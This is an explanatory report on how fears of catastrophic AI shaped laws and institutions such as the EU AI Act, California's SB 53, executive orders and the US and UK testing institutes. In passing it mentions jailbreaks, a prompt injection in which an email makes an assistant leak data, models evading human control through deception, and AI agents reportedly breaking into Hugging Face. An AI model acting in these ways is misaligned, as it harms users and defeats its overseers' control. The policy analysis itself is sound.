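# How AI safety concerns have shaped AI regulation, and whether the effects have been desirable

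## What are AI safety concerns, and how can one tell whether they shaped a law?

AI safety concerns are worries that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control. For example, someone might use a chatbot to design a pathogen, or a highly capable system might evade its human supervisors. Before 2023, almost no legislation addressed such scenarios. Since then, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models, while the United States and Britain have set up public institutes to test those models. Scholars, companies and campaigners disagree about how far the fear of catastrophe produced these measures and whether the measures do any good, and part of their disagreement is over terminology.

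### Two senses of "AI safety"

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophe, while the wide sense also includes preventing biased decisions, defective products and violations of rights. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds both senses in American policy documents written two years apart. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement from 2022, listed safe and effective systems as its first principle, under which it covered discrimination, careless use of data and the need for independent audits. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with mass casualties and enormous financial damage. Wang observes that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. A hiring program that marks down women's applications would fail on discrimination without causing mass casualties, and a chatbot that treats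 every applicant fairly might still explain how to make a nerve agent.

Researchers divide along similar lines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety camp to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated machines smarter than people as a threat to human survival. It traces the ethics camp to work on fairness, accountability and social injustice. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. The camps are probably less separate than that figure suggests, since by the same keyword test about half of these authors had done work that touched both subjects.

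Some researchers reject the narrow sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on safe AI and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a standard engineering problem. They argue that tying "safety" to human extinction shuts out people who work on such problems, misleads the public and turns those who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. However, their sample leans towards ordinary engineering because it consists mainly of peer-reviewed work found by November 2023 and leaves out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe happens.

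The ambiguity of "safety" is useful in politics. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a notion loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around it. In Executive Order 14110 of 2023, President Biden used the word for civil rights and workplace disruption as well as biosecurity. At the British government's AI safety summit that November, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" So the word "safety" in a law's title is very weak evidence that anyone had catastrophe in mind.

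### Regulating uses, models or developers

Most of the AI systems that regulators dealt with before 2023 did a single job. A credit-scoring program, for example, learns from past loans to predict who will repay. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that American regulators applied existing sector rules to such programs in employment, credit, housing and public benefits, and that some places, including New York City, turned to audits and similar checks. State legislatures had barely begun to pass AI laws. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one AI-related state law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

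Europe followed the same logic and went further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It banned unacceptable uses, imposed mandatory requirements on high-risk systems and required little more than transparency from the rest. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that the Act that followed bans social scoring and treats systems for hiring, education and border control as high-risk. Lawyers call this approach use-based regulation, because a company's duties depend on what it or its customers do with the technology.

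A general-purpose AI model fits that scheme badly. A language model learns by predicting missing words in a large amount of text, and can then draft a contract, write software or tell a bedtime story. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act therefore defines a general-purpose model as one that is general, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and is easy for other companies to build into their own products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's order and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU Act are related to "frontier model" but not synonymous with it.

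To give courts a definition of "most capable" that they can apply, lawmakers have mostly relied on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for using computation. It tracks capability closely among models of one type, officials can measure it, and large amounts of it cost so much that small developers automatically fall outside the rules.

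A model-based law attaches duties to a property of the model, as SB 1047 would have done. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating the company instead. Its sample clause would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, whatever models result. SB 53 combines the two approaches. It covers developers of models above a computation threshold, but places the heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main duty is to write a safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

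The choice of target matters because each one misses something. Suppose criminals use an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that under a purely use-based regime, the police would pursue each case and the model's developer might face no consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive would arise during a model's training, when its eventual users can neither see nor correct it. But a rule that applies to a model across all its uses can only address what those uses have in common, which is not much. Wang, Barocas and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", since the amount of computation behind a model is a poor guide to what happens when a landlord screens tenants with it. Company-based rules cover some things that the other two miss, such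 as careless vetting of staff or the theft of research secrets, but they don't address the landlord's use of the model either.

People who fear catastrophe therefore tend to want rules for models and developers, while people who fear discrimination tend to want rules for uses of AI. So the target of a law is a clue to which concern shaped it, but not proof. A lawmaker with no interest in catastrophe might still regulate a general-purpose model because thousands of other products depend on it.

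### Evidence that a concern shaped a law

Better evidence comes from a law's wording, the people who drafted and sponsored it, its timing, and the differences between the final version and earlier drafts. SB 53 is a good test case because its history is better documented than that of most laws.

The wording of California's SB 53 is unusually clear about the concerns behind it. The legislature's findings name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade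 the control of its developer or user. The last item very likely came from the literature on catastrophic AI risk. The EU Act is less clear. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it covers concerns about both pandemics and discrimination.

When a bill's wording leaves its motives unclear, its sponsors and supporters can help to show them. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three outside organisations as the source of the later bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The bill's supporters included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but also the state's labour federation, the children's advocates Common Sense Media, and Oakland Privacy. A California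 State Assembly committee analysis adds Anthropic, a frontier developer. Such lists show who wanted a bill to pass, but they are weaker evidence of who put a given clause into it, or why. Official committees' reports are often more useful for that than the bills, which, as Migineishvili and colleagues note, record only the outcome of a debate. In California, Newsom convened a working group after his veto, and the Secure AI Project's letter of support matches the main provisions of SB 53, one by one, to the recommendations in that group's report.

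Timing alone is weak evidence that safety concerns shaped a law. Texas legislators seriously considered HB 1709 until mid-March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release and about six months after the fight over SB 1047, but it was a civil-rights bill. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or schooling. Its text could have been much the same if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI. ChatGPT drew attention to AI in general, so fear of catastrophe and older worries about bias grew at the same time, and timing can't show which of them led to a bill. Timing can rule influence out, however. The alarm of 2023 could not have affected what the European Commission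 had already written in April 2021.

Comparing drafts is usually the most informative test, because so much else stays fixed. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, a means of shutting models down and third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state oversight board. SB 53, which came from the same senator a year later, has none of these provisions. It requires developers to publish what they do and to report serious incidents. Both bills are about catastrophe, so the concern survived the veto of SB 1047, but the state could demand less because of it. SB 53 itself also changed, though less. The Secure AI Project's letter describes a version in which the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation. Under the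 enacted text, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can only recommend changes to the legislature. Drafts can show that a power was cut back but usually not who insisted on it, so one also has to look at the sponsors and the committee papers.

The most convincing evidence that safety concerns shaped a law is a clause that names a catastrophic hazard and was added to a later draft after identifiable people argued for it. The EU AI Act allows this kind of comparison, because its drafters added rules for general-purpose models to a proposal that had sorted uses of AI by risk.

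### Judging whether the effects are desirable

A law prompted by fear of catastrophe can be good or bad. Five criteria help to decide which: how far it reduces the risk it targets, how well it covers other harms, how it affects costs and competition, how well it lets the authorities learn and adapt, and whether it has democratic legitimacy.

Risk reduction comes first, but nobody can measure it directly because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Observers must rely on intermediate signs, such as whether developers test more thoroughly or hold back a dangerous model. Coverage of other harms is easier to check, because one can read a law to see whether it helps someone whom an algorithm has unfairly refused a loan. It is harder to find out whether the effort spent on frontier models displaced a law that would have helped that person.

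The cost of a law can depend as much on how many organisations it covers as on how strict its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under HB 1709 a company might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is an unfriendly reading of the bill, but they think the text supports it. They estimate that frontier rules, by contrast, cover perhaps five to ten American firms. Laws can also cost the state money. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants under a version of SB 53 that would have sent it incident reports.

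The capacity to learn about AI's risks deserves more weight than it usually gets. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and officials find out how large those risks are. A law that targets the right hazard can therefore still be badly designed if it discourages this learning. They warn that if legal duties began only once a developer discovered a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

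A law's legitimacy depends on more than how many legislators voted for it. Fry argues that every risk-based law contains value judgments about who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and that these tend to favour groups who already have influence. This would apply even to a law with broad support, such as SB 53, which passed the California Senate 37–0 in May 2025 and, after amendment, the Assembly 45–7 in September. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, treat the legitimacy of the EU's rules for general-purpose models as an open question. They also raise doubts about whether anyone can enforce the rules and how well they will age.

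All five yardsticks should compare a law with what would have existed without it, because any real statute looks poor beside an ideal one. In the United States the realistic alternative has often been no statute. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported that Congress had enacted no law with broad authority over the development or use of AI. A critic who faults SB 53 for ignoring discrimination at work therefore has to show that California would otherwise have passed something better on discrimination.

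The benefits credited to SB 53 should also be compared with what would have happened without it. Fraud and many other harmful uses of AI were already illegal. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's benefits therefore come from making those promises binding and filling the gaps, and include very little of what the companies were doing anyway. In Europe the baseline is different. The Commission had published a full proposal two years before the alarm of 2023, so the alternative to the present Act was very probably another AI Act, with weaker rules for general-purpose models or none.

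## How did fears of catastrophic AI reach lawmakers?

The alarm about AI in 2023 began outside government. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, but Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, counts the letter among the events of early 2023 that made people notice AI and, in some cases, fear it. By the end of that year the fear had reached lawmakers through a second public statement, testimony in Congress, a detailed proposal for regulation and an international summit.

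### From open letters to Bletchley Park

Unlike the pause letter, the statement that followed in May 2023 demanded nothing of companies, and company executives signed it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised the statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), hundreds of scientists and executives signed it when lawmakers had barely begun to think about chatbots. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it, but it gave officials no idea what to do.

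Some company heads had already been more specific. On 16 May, two weeks before the statement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that he wanted Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, then put licensing into a legislative framework, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The industry was divided on the idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". Researchers also gave warnings in testimony. After hearing Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, and others in September, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

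The British government changed course within months. Its policy paper of March 2023 barely mentioned existential risk, but in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. Ministers, executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park that November and focused on "frontier" risks, including catastrophic ones. AI companies agreed to give governments a role in testing models before release, and Britain and the United States announced institutes that could do the testing.

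AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies how automated decisions affect people, thought the British government had given its attention to the groups that least needed it. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh accepts research on novel dangers but objects to the imbalance of power. Organisations that worried about catastrophe already had money, ties to technology companies and a story that journalists liked to write. People whom software had wrongly refused welfare payments had none of these, nor did the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT for between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Marsh wanted the new institutes to examine labour conditions and environmental damage as well as dangerous capabilities, and to involve the public through citizens' assemblies.

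Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended the summit's focus by saying that nobody in the global discussions had worked in depth on the frontier alone. Marsh replies that well-funded organisations were doing exactly that. Both could be right, since private groups had studied these risks for years and governments had hardly begun. Marsh also concedes that the agreement on testing could help to enforce Europe's rules for high-risk systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly accepts that long-term risks are serious but rejects treating artificial general intelligence as the only thing that matters.

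### A blueprint for regulating frontier models

The open letters gave lawmakers a reason to act but very little to put in a bill. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) supplied the missing detail in July. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, and companies that the proposed rules would cover, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. Its authors did not think that the models of mid-2023 had reached this point, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might. The paper then described three problems that ordinary regulation would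 struggle with.

The first is that dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. More computation lowers a model's overall error rate smoothly, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Users can find further capabilities after a model is released. One discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and customers can also retrain a model on their own data or connect it to a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers already disputed the abrupt jumps, but their own argument doesn't depend on them. It requires only that testers sometimes miss an ability, and nobody can test for every possible task.

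Deployment safety is a separate problem, because a developer that knows about a dangerous capability may still be unable to block it. Users had found prompts that made models ignore their safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant would leak its owner's data. Developers cannot simply remove the harmful skills, because a model that can write a company newsletter can also write propaganda.

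The last problem is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was vastly cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Models also spread quickly. After Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week. When a developer kept its model private, others commonly matched or beat its results within one to two years.

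Together, these problems weaken rules that apply only to particular uses. A developer might release a model without noticing that it can help design a pathogen. By the time anyone finds out, thousands of people may have copies, and regulators can't inspect a terrorist who has one the way they inspect a hospital or a bank. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin while the developer is still building the model.

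They proposed three kinds of remedy. Researchers, companies and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, possibly under government coordination. Developers would register with regulators and report to them, and regulators would also learn from audits and protected whistleblowers. Governments would need ways to make developers comply, ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, which requires a company to test a new drug before selling it. A development licence would apply earlier, as American rules for experimental aircraft do, because thieves can steal a model before its release. The paper reserved licences for the riskiest activities and warned that requiring them for the AI systems of 2023 might be excessive.

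Lawmakers have adopted reporting requirements more fully than safety standards or licensing. The EU AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, test their models and report serious incidents. SB 53 also relies on disclosure and incident reports, and both laws provide for fines. Standards have advanced less, since SB 53 largely leaves each developer to write its own safety framework. Neither law requires a licence, and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan never passed. The vetoed SB 1047 would have come closer to licensing by banning the release of unreasonably risky models. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would add review by independent verification organisations to publication and incident reporting (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It had not become law by the beginning of December 2026.

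One figure in later regulation also traces to the paper, or at least to the discussions around it. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues cite estimates that no model had yet been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later, and so does SB 53.

### Did philanthropists buy influence?

Open Philanthropy funded many of the people who brought these ideas to Washington. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology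 specialists in government. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Blumenthal.

The think tanks received far more. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The Center for AI Safety got $5.2 million a few months before it organised the extinction statement. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for policy training and for research that policymakers need, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). It got another $10 million for biosecurity in May, and $10.5 million in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).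 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all $26 million at his discretion. He also sat on a trust that helps to govern Anthropic.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the network was steering Congress away from problems with systems already in use. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest, because the fellows might be helping to write rules for companies in which their backers had a stake. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

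Those named rejected both charges. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was not actively involved in choosing, training or placing fellows, that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that the OpenAI grant was not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs. But Politico found a 2022 document stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though also that it expected no particular worldview. RAND and CSET said funders had no control over their conclusions, and the senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions.

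The money and the placements are well documented, but it is much harder to show that they changed a law. The best evidence concerns RAND. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that he wanted it kept private because it was unfinished. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which summarises a later Politico report, says that RAND helped to draft the order that introduced reporting requirements for AI developers. So people in this network very likely influenced the order, but they did not get licensing. The grants may not have produced that influence, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White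 House and might have had it anyway.

The evidence on bill sponsorship is weaker. In California an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. This connects an Open Philanthropy grantee to the bill but does not show that Open Philanthropy paid for the bill or influenced its contents.

In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate (Fortune, 2025). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the gap could have other causes, such as Americans' worries about their jobs or electricity bills.

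### The retreat of 2025

By the time Sacks complained, safety advocates had been losing ground for more than a year. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues they used the political opening after ChatGPT too early. To win strict rules for systems that did not yet exist, they had to describe vivid dangers, and some officials came to expect AI-designed pathogens sooner than the evidence justified. When later research suggested that the biological risk from existing models was limited, the advocates lost credibility. Such rules also impose costs immediately, while few people notice any disasters they prevent. Leicht thinks advocates should have put more effort into government testing institutes, which attracted much less opposition, and waited for the risks to become more tangible before asking for binding rules.

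International meetings soon reflected the change. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, governments and investors focused on economic opportunity, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Kraus compares two documents from the G7, the group of large democratic economies. In its 2023 code of conduct, the group asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that can copy themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety".

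Kraus gives much of the responsibility to the Trump administration, but also points to competition with China, pressure from industry and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. The French case supports his view that there was more than one cause. France had proposed adding general-purpose models to the EU AI Act, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. The ambiguity of "safety" had helped different groups to cooperate, but in the United States it now also allowed their opponents to attack them all together. Senator Ted Cruz accused one non-profit organisation of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that he linked to censorship about race and gender.

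### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

The risks became more tangible in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the new warnings came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the pace needed managing. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide after these calls. It also reports that alarm had already grown after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that his colleagues believed AI could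 kill everyone by the end of the decade.

This time senior Republicans took part in the response. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test models. They also discussed a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe release. That would reverse the 2023 licensing idea, under which a developer would have had to ask permission first. Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign such a bill.

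On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for frontier AI. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check models before release. The dangers she lists include chemical and biological threats, loss of human control and agents that escape from secure testing environments. The framework also calls for human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit, so it combines both senses of "safety". It is not entirely clear how binding the standards would be. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the choice of NIST because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary, while National Law Review's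 *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reads Cantwell as wanting enforceable ones.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The campaign debate about AI was mostly about data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Lau and colleagues describe the same poll as covering "AI and data centers", so it is unclear how many voters had AI itself in mind. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI was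 doing more harm than good.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, so these figures should not be read as fear of catastrophe. Still, voters who are angry about water and electricity give politicians a reason to be tough on AI companies, and some politicians will use that opening to push for rules on catastrophic risk.

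The day after the election, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called in a post for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed the post, MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports. Democrats in line to chair committees were more cautious. Cantwell, who was positioned to chair Senate Commerce, had her framework of standards and audits. Zoe Lofgren, who was poised to chair the House Science Committee, named AI as a legislative priority alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, she said politicisation might make AI the hardest of the three. Some incoming committee leaders also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, Lau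 and colleagues note.

Any new law would be hard to pass, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's approval or 60 Senate votes, so National Law Review expects oversight to come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

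## Why did the United States and Britain build testing institutes instead of passing national laws?

At the beginning of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a national law on frontier AI, but both had a government institute that tests frontier models. The main reason is that institutes are much easier to create than laws. A president or prime minister can set one up without a legislative vote, and companies have little reason to fight an institute that needs their consent to test anything. In the United States, legislation also stalled over whether a federal law should displace state laws. British ministers promised a law and then kept putting it off.

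### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies but not to create new legal powers, so any duty it puts on companies must be based on an existing statute. For frontier models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence.

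Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that develop "dual-use foundation models" or own very large computing clusters, according to Mondaq. The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations. Developers had to report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results, but did not need permission to train or release anything. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have disclosed their plans for the next six months and then answered the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

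The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act. Earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production problems, and Mercatus thought the Act's definition of national defence was too narrow to support regulation of AI. But Biden's order asked for information, and the Act does authorise surveys of industry, so the objection was weaker than it would have been against a licensing requirement.

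The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also covered safety in the broad sense, as its opening section makes clear. Later sections of the order told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law where AI was involved, and the Labor Department to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors and good practice for employers. These sections mostly told agencies how to use their existing powers.

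President Trump revoked all of Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government lost the basis for its main compulsory source of information about frontier training, although the quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal. Agencies lost their instructions and deadlines on discrimination and work, but the civil rights statutes remained in force. The revocation therefore removed a federal plan more than a body of binding law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* finds only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in Biden's order, and describes both as minor compared with what Trump's own officials later did.

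### What the institutes test, and by what right

The British institute began in early 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of public money. The American one followed in November, inside the Commerce Department. Both concentrate on dangers to national security, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The British institute also studies whether models could escape human control and how easily users can defeat the models' safeguards.

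Neither institute has a general legal right to see a model. The American institute relies on agreements with individual companies, and by mid-2026 it had agreements for testing before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These agreements give officials technical knowledge they would otherwise lack, but each company decides whether to sign. The institute's position is also insecure. Congress has never formally authorised it, so a commerce secretary can change its purpose without a vote, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

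In June 2025, Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kraus reports that its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few months earlier. Kraus allows that this might be seen as a surface-level rebranding, but the British institute, which had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, also announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

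Officials dropped the word "safety" in both renamings but kept the tests for catastrophic risks, which are much of what the word covers in its narrow sense. Work on bias did not fare as well. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's guide to managing AI risks, but it also called for the government to lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

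Britain's institute was meant to work alongside a law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Kraus found in August 2025 that the government was still delaying legislation, although it had published a plan for AI's economic opportunities. Kraus also suggests that foreign leaders who want good relations with Trump may hesitate to adopt policies he dislikes. That may explain part of the British delay, but ministers also had their own reasons to court investment. In September 2026 the government still had no bill on frontier AI before Parliament.

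### From voluntary testing to government approval

The Trump administration became more interested in testing in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require companies to prove such models safe before releasing them.

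The administration abandoned a stricter version of the order after companies complained of overregulation. Two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a milder one. Defense One (2026) reports that it encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline. The order also forbids agencies from requiring licences or advance clearance.

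Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. According to the Center for American Progress, this forced Anthropic to withdraw both from the public. On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. Officials then finished the "voluntary framework" that the June order had called for, but did not publish it.

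The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. Its evidence comes from two companies over one summer, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But its criticism of the method is persuasive, because companies had to satisfy officials whose criteria were secret, and no law set a time limit for decisions or a process for appeals. The think tank also worries that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model, though it has no evidence that either happened. Without a statute, the government could still restrict frontier models, but few rules governed how it did so.

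### The effort to displace state laws

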